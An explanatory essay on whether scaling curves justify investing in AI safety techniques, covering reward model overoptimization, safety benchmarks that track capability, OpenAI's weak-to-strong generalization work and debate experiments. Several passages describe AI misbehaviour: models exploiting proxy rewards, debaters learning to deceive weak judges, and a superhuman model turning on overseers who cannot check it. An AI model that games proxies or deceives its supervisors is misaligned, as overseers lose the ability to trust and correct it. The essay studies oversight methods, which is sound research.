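# Scaling curves as grounds for investing in AI safety techniques

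## How scaling curves became evidence in AI research

A scaling curve is a plot of a score against something that developers can increase, such as the size of an AI model, the amount of text it learns from, or the computing power ("compute") used to train it. When the points fall along a smooth line, people naturally extend the line to forecast scores at larger scales. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have relied on such forecasts since 2020 when deciding how to spend their training budgets. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, then began plotting curves for their own techniques, and a smooth curve became an argument for giving a technique more money and staff.

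Scaling curves are appealing because many safety techniques are meant for systems that nobody has built yet, while experimenters can only test them on systems that exist. Trend lines offer a way to estimate how the techniques will perform on future systems. But the vertical axis usually shows a proxy metric, a score that is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome people care about. Here that outcome is safety value, meaning how far a technique prevents or detects failures in the systems and conditions it targets. A curve can be smooth even when safety value stays flat or falls.

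### The formula behind the curves

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a scaling curve in order to predict results at larger scale. The usual choice is a power law with a floor:

L(N) = aN^(−b) + e

L is the loss, an error score that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the scale, often the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), though it can also be the amount of data or compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the loss falls as N grows. The constant e is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is not fully predictable.

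If b = 0.1 and the loss has no floor, ten times the scale multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of 21%. The next tenfold increase removes another 21% of what remains. Halving the loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the scale. A floor makes the cut smaller. If the loss starts at 3.0 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, a tenfold increase in scale reduces only the other 1.3, and the total falls to about 2.73, a cut of 9%.

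Researchers usually draw these curves on log-log axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

log(L − e) = log a − b log N

which is a straight line with slope −b. Hence the ruler-straight plots in so many papers. The straightness can flatter, though. A last centimetre of line may stand for a tenfold increase in cost, and nobody can subtract the floor without first estimating it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, because the slope can change from one experimental regime to another.

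### From a fitted line to a training budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

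The advice on allocation changed how developers used their compute. They were told to put most of any additional compute into a bigger model and only a little into more data. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

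Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was the wrong way to split compute between model size and data. They trained over 400 models, fitted a scaling law that included a floor on the loss, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

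This is about the strongest evidence one could have that a scaling law is useful. A developer can typically afford to train a model of that size only once, and here the developer worked out how to do it from a line fitted to small experiments. But the 2020 line had also fitted its points well. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the schedule on which the learning rate declines. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and the true trend bends slightly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later partly reconstructed the data behind the 2022 fit and challenged its confidence intervals.

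Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that the trends must level off eventually, although their formulas set no lower limit on loss. They calculated that two of their laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also said it remained to be seen whether a lower loss would mean better results on the tasks people care about.

### The case for investing in a safety technique

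Safety researchers also wanted such forecasts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to predict how far a developer can optimize a model against a learned stand-in for human judgement before the results get worse. Over the next two years, researchers published scaling curves for weak models supervising stronger ones, for AI debaters arguing before a weaker judge, and for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

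Getting from a curve like these to a decision about money takes four premises:

1. The fit is real. The points follow the line because of how the technique works, and would still do so with more models or different settings.
2. The trend continues beyond the measured range, as far as the systems that the technique is for.
3. The metric tracks safety value.
4. The technique beats cheaper alternatives, one of which is to do nothing and wait for better models.

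The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and thought them independent, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance. The curve is direct evidence only about the fit, and weaker evidence about whether the trend will continue. It provides no evidence about whether the metric tracks safety value.

Even the fit deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a trend across a few models can disappear when more are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety of AI agents. Across the first seven models there appeared to be a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless also carried out harmful tasks more readily, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew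 random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

Researchers can also miss a scaling law that exists if they don't tune their small models properly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in language models with as few as 4 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but it was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

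Their results on extrapolation are less encouraging. They estimated the same law several times from separate samples, each with 128 runs at four model sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, where the prediction depends mostly on the floor, because their estimates of the floor varied greatly. The laws did extrapolate well over about one order of magnitude, but safety arguments usually require extrapolating further. A change of design can also make the forecast inaccurate. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed over 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and found that several newer architectures often depart from the classic patterns.

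### A proxy that rises while the true score falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the first clear example in AI safety of a metric diverging from what it was meant to measure. Their example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of making a language model helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then optimises the language model to score highly with the reward model, which serves as a proxy for people's preferences.

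Researchers had often noticed that optimising a language model too much against a reward model makes its answers worse, an effect they call reward model overoptimization. Nobody had measured it carefully, because that would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score as they went.

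They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and they wrote d for its square root. The gold score R then followed simple formulas:

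- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α measures the early gain and β measures the damage that builds up with distance. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The proxy score kept rising roughly linearly with d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline began later, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

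The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, also correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Yet the premise about the metric can fail even when a curve fits and extrapolates this well. A developer who plotted only the proxy score would have seen steady improvement while the score it stood in for declined.

A popular, less expensive alternative is to penalise the model during training for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training earlier, though the researchers thought that result might depend on their settings.

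The gold reward was itself a model, so the study did not measure the further gap between what people choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought more capable systems might one day do so and break the trends, and advised caution in extrapolating.

Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts on answers standing in for the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the quantity of preference data matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

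√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. If K is too large for the data, the extra optimisation risks making the answers worse. The logarithm is severe: on this formula, a developer short of data who wanted to double the gain would have to go from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion.

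### Safety scores that track general capability

A metric can also mislead by rising for reasons unrelated to the technique. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far common safety benchmarks simply measure a model's capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using the statistical component that explained about 70% of the variation across 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a correlation of 100% would mean an identical order.

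| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, common in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
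| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row, so a negative figure means that more capable models did worse. About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

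Capability correlation is a particular problem for scaling curves because a curve with model size on its horizontal axis necessarily compares different models. One of the study's examples is the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The score can be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model, but across different language models it correlates 95.5% with accuracy, so it is unreliable for the comparisons a scaling curve makes.

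A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure a real safety property that improves as models improve. But in that case the premise about cheaper alternatives is in doubt, since the property would have improved anyway. Ren and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. They also say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

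Research from 2026 qualifies the earlier findings without overturning them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only social bias test in a commercial model's release documents, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. Results also depend on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and one standard score, but only 0.16 between general knowledge and the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models.

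### How often tasks follow a predictable line

Later evidence partly answers Kaplan's open question of whether a smoothly falling loss means smoothly improving performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably enough to extrapolate. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

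The pattern for a given task also varied between studies. The researchers compared ten tasks that two studies had in common, and the pattern differed for three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trend followed a clean scaling law in one study and changed direction in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse the conclusion about which training data was better.

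These findings all rest on data from two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might solve the problem. Two other papers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) treats task performance as a predictable function of a few observable quantities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that forecasts are noisier for tasks than for loss, but reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions.

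Whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities seems to depend most on the training data. In the 2026 follow-up on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that they do as long as the pretraining data stays the same. When the data changes, the correspondence no longer holds. This would help explain why *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports models with nearly identical loss but quite different task results.

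A more flexible method may predict some of what standard scaling laws miss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network instead of a fixed formula and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than a standard type of scaling law did. It also notes that an average over many tasks can follow a smooth curve while individual tasks stall or get worse. A safety technique usually has one job, such as catching harmful requests, and a smooth average is weak evidence about any single job.

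## December 2023: OpenAI's curves for weak models supervising strong ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future system writes a million lines of code, its users may be unable to judge whether the program follows their instructions or is safe to run. Much of the feedback they give will then be wrong. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

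The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), came out that December. It proposed an experiment that needs neither a superhuman system nor human labellers. A small language model stands in for the human, and a large one stands in for the superhuman system. The researchers train the large model on the small model's flawed labels and measure how much better than those labels it performs.

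### A small model in place of a human

The experiment starts from pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, and has three steps:

1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers train a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. The small model then labels the other half, with mistakes.
2. **Strong student.** They train a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. **Strong ceiling.** They train the same large model on the correct labels instead. Its score stands for the best the model can do on the task.

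The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student scores higher than its supervisor. It isn't obvious that this should happen, since training rewards the student for copying the supervisor, including its mistakes. The researchers hope that the large model has already more or less learned the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. Getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has is called elicitation.

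All the models came from the GPT-4 family, shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their experiments until they had settled on their methods, which guarded against tuning the methods to the cases used to test them.

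### The arithmetic of the recovery score

To compare results across tasks, the team defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Because PGR is a ratio, very different results can have the same PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 76, and the student would have scored 80 if trained on correct labels. The student has closed 16 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.8. If the three scores are instead 78, 79.6 and 80, the student has closed only 1.6 points of a 2-point gap, but PGR is still 0.8.

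| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if the student scores a point lower | PGR if it scores a point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 78 | 79.6 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

One point of noise moves PGR by 0.05 when the gap is wide and by 0.5 when it is narrow. One point is a small amount of noise. The study's test set has 5,000 chess puzzles, and on that many questions an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling alone. Errors in the other two scores also affect PGR. If the ceiling in the narrow case were measured at 79 instead of 80, PGR would be 1.6.

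The ceiling also changes with student size, which further complicates a plot of PGR against student size. In a small side experiment on image recognition by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%. PGR can also rise while the student falls further short of its ceiling. If a supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling rises from 70 to 90 as the student grows, PGR could improve from 0.5 to 0.6 while the shortfall widened from 5 points to 12. For safety, the shortfall may well be what matters, since it consists of mistakes that better labels would have prevented.

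### Curves for three kinds of task

The encouraging curve came from 22 standard language datasets, including ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Even the weakest supervisors let much larger students recover more than 20% of the gap. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. This rise is a good sign because it suggests that elicitation gets easier as models improve.

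The figures for the widest gap are less clear. Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4, trained in the plain way on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovers about half of the gap, but their detailed results give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The curve is also a median across tasks, and individual tasks varied a good deal. The researchers replaced the dataset names with numbers in the plots for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether the ethics questions did better than the sentiment questions.

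On chess puzzles, where models had to find the best first move, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no task training.

The third setting was reward modelling on the preference data OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, and larger models did not do much better.

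The worst curve belonged to the task closest to real alignment work. Training a reward model is a step in making ChatGPT behave as its users want, whereas the chess puzzles and language benchmarks only stand in for such work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given days before the paper appeared, Burns (2023) said that reward modelling was arguably what the team cared about more, and that good generalization on such tasks was "still a totally open problem". Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said after leaving the company, in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), that he did not care that much about the language tasks, and that anyone who saw only their plot would expect the method to work a lot better than it does.

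OpenAI took the flat curve as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback would scale poorly to superhuman models, so the problem was real, and the rising curve as a sign that researchers could make progress on it. Each reading is reasonable, but together they mean that almost any set of curves would have supported more research, so the case for funding did not depend much on the slope.

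### Attempts to raise the curves

The largest improvement came from a change to the training objective that the team called an auxiliary confidence loss. Plain training pulls the student towards the supervisor's labels, right or wrong. The new objective also pulls it towards its own opinion:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the supervisor's probability, and h is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, an error score that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

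The formula amounts to training the student on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance that the answer is yes (w = 0.3), and the student, well into its training, gives 90%, which rounds to 1 (h = 1). With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student's prediction down towards 0.3, while the blended label lets it differ from the supervisor's and keep most of its confidence.

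The paper's best-known result is that the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In his talk, Burns described a supervisor with roughly 60% accuracy producing a student with more than 80%, and said the method brought large improvements on about three quarters of the tasks.

The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It could also fail on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. These results make sense because the method strengthens the student's existing predictions, which helps only if they are better than the supervisor's. The method also relies on knowing roughly how common each answer is. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of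 each batch counted as yes, which suited datasets that they had balanced in advance. A detector for rare harmful behaviour would need a different threshold, and its developers would have to estimate it from the weak labels. OpenAI acknowledged in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", which was the setting that mattered most.

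For chess, the team tried bootstrapping through two intermediate model sizes. They trained a slightly larger model on the smallest model's labels, had it label new puzzles for the next size up, and so on. PGR improved, most of all for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising where it had previously levelled off. Many alignment plans use a similar process, in which people align a slightly superhuman system and then use it to help align a smarter one. But bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues explain that it helps when results are worse for wide gaps between supervisor and student than for narrow ones, which was not the case in those two settings.

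A method the team called generative finetuning improved the results on reward modelling a little. Before the student saw any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers, without telling it which answers people had preferred. They wanted to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. Part of the gain may have come from leaked information, since humans or stronger models had written some of the answers.

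Several standard techniques, including dropout, stronger weight decay and averaging a model's parameters over training, brought no significant improvement, although the team did not carefully tune all of them. No method worked in every setting. Burns and colleagues presented the successful ones as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

OpenAI's researchers also compared training the strong models with a simpler alternative, prompting them with a few examples. On seven language tasks, prompting did poorly for most model sizes. For the largest models it became competitive with training, and when the examples were labeled by the weak model, it matched or beat plain weak-to-strong training. Training with the confidence loss generally remained ahead. Several readers took this as a sign that the strong models could already do the tasks and that the weak labels added little. Burns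 expects prompting to break down for superhuman models, since a prompted model predicts the sort of text people write. That may be right, but the comparison still weakens the rising curve as evidence for this technique in particular, because some of the rise may only reflect that larger models need less help to show what they can do.

### Reasons the trend might not continue

The most serious problem the researchers raise is what they call imitation saliency. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, mistakes included. Given human labels, it might learn to predict the labeller instead of using its own better judgement. The GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded agreement.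 The curve therefore rises partly because a small model's errors are hard for a large model to copy.

The team tested what happens when the student can easily copy the supervisor. They added the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and asked the student for its own answer. This made copying trivial without changing the supervisor's accuracy. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

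Other experiments in the paper support this. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, students could filter out much of the noise and do far better than their labels. When they built a supervisor whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on it. Human errors are not random, and models are trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. The artificial sentence is an extreme case, and real human errors probably lie somewhere in between, but these curves don't show where.

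The student can also overfit to the weak labels. On reward modelling, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data even once. The longer it trained, the more of the supervisor's errors it picked up. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Early stopping with correct labels, combined with generative finetuning, raised PGR on reward modelling to 30 to 40%, so the flat curve may understate what a better method could do. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data and plain training should copy its supervisor perfectly and score a PGR of zero. The height of a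 curve therefore depends partly on how much training the researchers chose to give.

The paper's other main caution is pretraining leakage. The models' pretraining text probably included people giving good answers to questions much like the test questions. People may never have written down a superhuman model's most important knowledge, so it could be harder to elicit. The image experiment offers some reassurance, since its students had learned from pictures without any labels and still recovered around half of the gap. But it is one experiment on a very different kind of task.

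Burns and colleagues drew curves but fitted no scaling law to PGR. They list as an open question whether scaling laws could reliably extrapolate the error across many orders of magnitude. In a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike guessed that the team needed techniques for models up to about four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond human level. The paper's models covered a wider range than that, but people could check the answers of every model.

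Researchers will not be able to compute PGR for the systems the method is meant for, because the calculation requires a strong ceiling, which in turn requires correct labels. An audience member raised this at Burns's talk, noting that the researchers knew the test accuracy and asking how anyone would know that a model had generalised as its human labellers intended. Burns said there was no obvious answer. He suggested checking how many different generalisations fit the same training labels. If several fit and they disagree, nobody should trust the result.

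### An objection to the analogy

Soon after publication, a reader in an online discussion objected that it was unclear what the experiment was an analogy for. If people train a superintelligent system on their preferences and it adopts those preferences as they are, that sounds like good news, but Burns and colleagues count a student that imitates its teacher as a failure.

Their view makes sense when people know what outcome they want but cannot tell which of the system's actions would bring it about. In that case, the objector continued, people's labels would be close to guesses, and it would be odd to train on them at all. Developers would do better to teach the system to follow instructions on tasks that people can judge, and then ask it for what they want.

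Leike's companion post gives the best reply. Developers would collect labels only on questions that people can answer, if imperfectly, and would want the model trained on them to generalise the concept of "truth" to questions that people can't answer. The labels would then be informative, and it would be good for the model to ignore their errors. The similarly modest plan in the paper's appendix is to elicit particular judgements, such as whether a statement is true or whether some code has a security hole, and to leave the harder questions about human values for later.

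This answers the objection to the goal, but it describes a different experiment from the one that produced the curves. In the main experiment, the supervisor labelled the same kind of questions that the student was tested on. Leike's version also requires the student to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this separately, using correct labels, and got mixed results. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without that training, or slightly worse. The researchers thought it unclear which setup was closer to the real problem.

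Leike warned that using the approach where nobody can check the answers means taking "a leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model could probably tell when people were taking that leap, he said, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He said he was not a fan of the leap and saw other uses for the method, such as cross-checking a model that developers had trained in some other way. In his 2024 talk, he added that people differ from small models, so the results support an argument by analogy but prove nothing.

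### The grants and the end of the team

OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, together with the paper on 14 December 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Weak-to-strong generalization came first on the list of topics, ahead of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and methods that use AI to help people evaluate AI. A few days earlier, Burns had described a plan for $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper, but the prize money later went into the grants.

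OpenAI used the results to attract researchers, saying in its announcement that it wanted to "kickstart more research" and was especially keen to support work on weak-to-strong generalization. The documents do not show that the curves led to the funding. OpenAI announced the grants at the same time as the results, and the grants covered a much broader field. In July 2023, five months before the paper, it had already made a larger commitment, promising the Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

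The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. According to Quartz, OpenAI told Wired that other research efforts would absorb the work.

Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of them said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said that the team had faced the problem from the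 start. The pledge was also vague, and the team never learned whether the compute would be spread evenly over the four years or come mostly in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and emphasized testing the models then in development.

Any further explanation is inference. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Leike's complaint is consistent with that, but also with a dispute over priorities or the loss of Sutskever's influence inside the company. Neither Leike's stated reasons nor the accounts of Kahn's sources support the idea that the flat reward-modelling curve had reduced interest in the method. They concern compute and priorities, so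 the decision to close the team is very weak evidence about whether the technique was any good.

Weak-to-strong generalization remained a small field, with the equivalent of 2 to 20 people working on it full time, according to the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). But the recovery score (PGR) remained in use after the team disbanded. Starting in 2024, other groups used it to replicate and stress-test the results. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had AI agents do the research themselves with the score as their target, and the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

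## November 2023 to July 2024: judge accuracy plotted against debater skill

Weak-to-strong training relies on the strong model to learn to do better than the flawed human labels it is trained on, while debate tries to improve the labels. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, who might not have been able to answer it alone, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. For the next five years, researchers testing it as a form of oversight mostly used human debaters, because language models argued too badly.

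Between November 2023 and July 2024, three groups used language models as debaters and plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' skill. The first found no clear trend, the second found a clear rise, and the third found a weaker rise that depended on the task.

### How a debate works and why the slope matters

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one of them correct.
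2. They give each of two debaters, often copies of the same language model, one answer to defend.
3. The debaters write arguments, usually over several rounds, and can attack each other's claims.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In the full version of the method, developers also train the debaters and reward whichever one persuades the judge. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to give that reward, so developers could use the method on questions whose answers people can't check. But a model rewarded for persuasion might learn to deceive. Supporters of debate assume that lying is harder than telling the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

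The slope of the curve tests that assumption. People will not become much better judges as AI systems improve, so the experiment keeps the judge fixed and makes the debaters better at winning. If the judge becomes more accurate, training debaters to win should help the judge find the truth, but if accuracy falls, the same training would teach models to fool their supervisors. On questions with no known answer, developers could measure only how often a debater wins, and they would need a rising curve to justify using the win rate as a proxy for truth.

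Researchers also compare debate with baselines such as a naive judge, who answers without help, and consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A group at New York University (NYU) introduced consultancy in 2023 as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a member explained in a later talk (Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*). The group used people in every role, including members of the university's debating team. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reported that judges reached 84% accuracy with debate, about 10 percentage points more than with consultancy.

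### Rating debaters by Elo

To draw a curve, researchers need debaters of different strengths. They can use different language models, train one model to win debates through reinforcement learning, or use best-of-N sampling, in which another model picks the most persuasive of N arguments.

They then rate the debaters using the Elo system, which comes from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

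P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) rated GPT-4-Turbo at 141 when it submitted the best of 16 arguments, and Claude 2.1 at 79 when it submitted the best of four. With this 62-point gap, GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/(1 + 10^(−62/400)), or about 59%, of their debates. With a 100-point gap, the stronger debater should win 64%. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides, so neither benefited from having the easier answer to defend.

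Elo ratings depend only on whom the judge preferred. To bring in the truth, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is the probability that the correct side wins:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

Here A is the debater's rating on the correct side minus its rating on the wrong side. If A is 0, the judge is right half the time. If A is about 200, the judge is right 76% of the time. If a model became 100 points better at defending both correct and wrong answers, A and the judge's accuracy would stay the same. The curve rises only if skill helps the correct side more than the wrong side.

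### Stories the judge cannot see

All three studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. In an example from *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), the judge had to decide whether a character called Johnny was amused by a Mrs. Perkins (the correct answer) or whether she was using him in her plan. Both debaters supported their case with real quotations.

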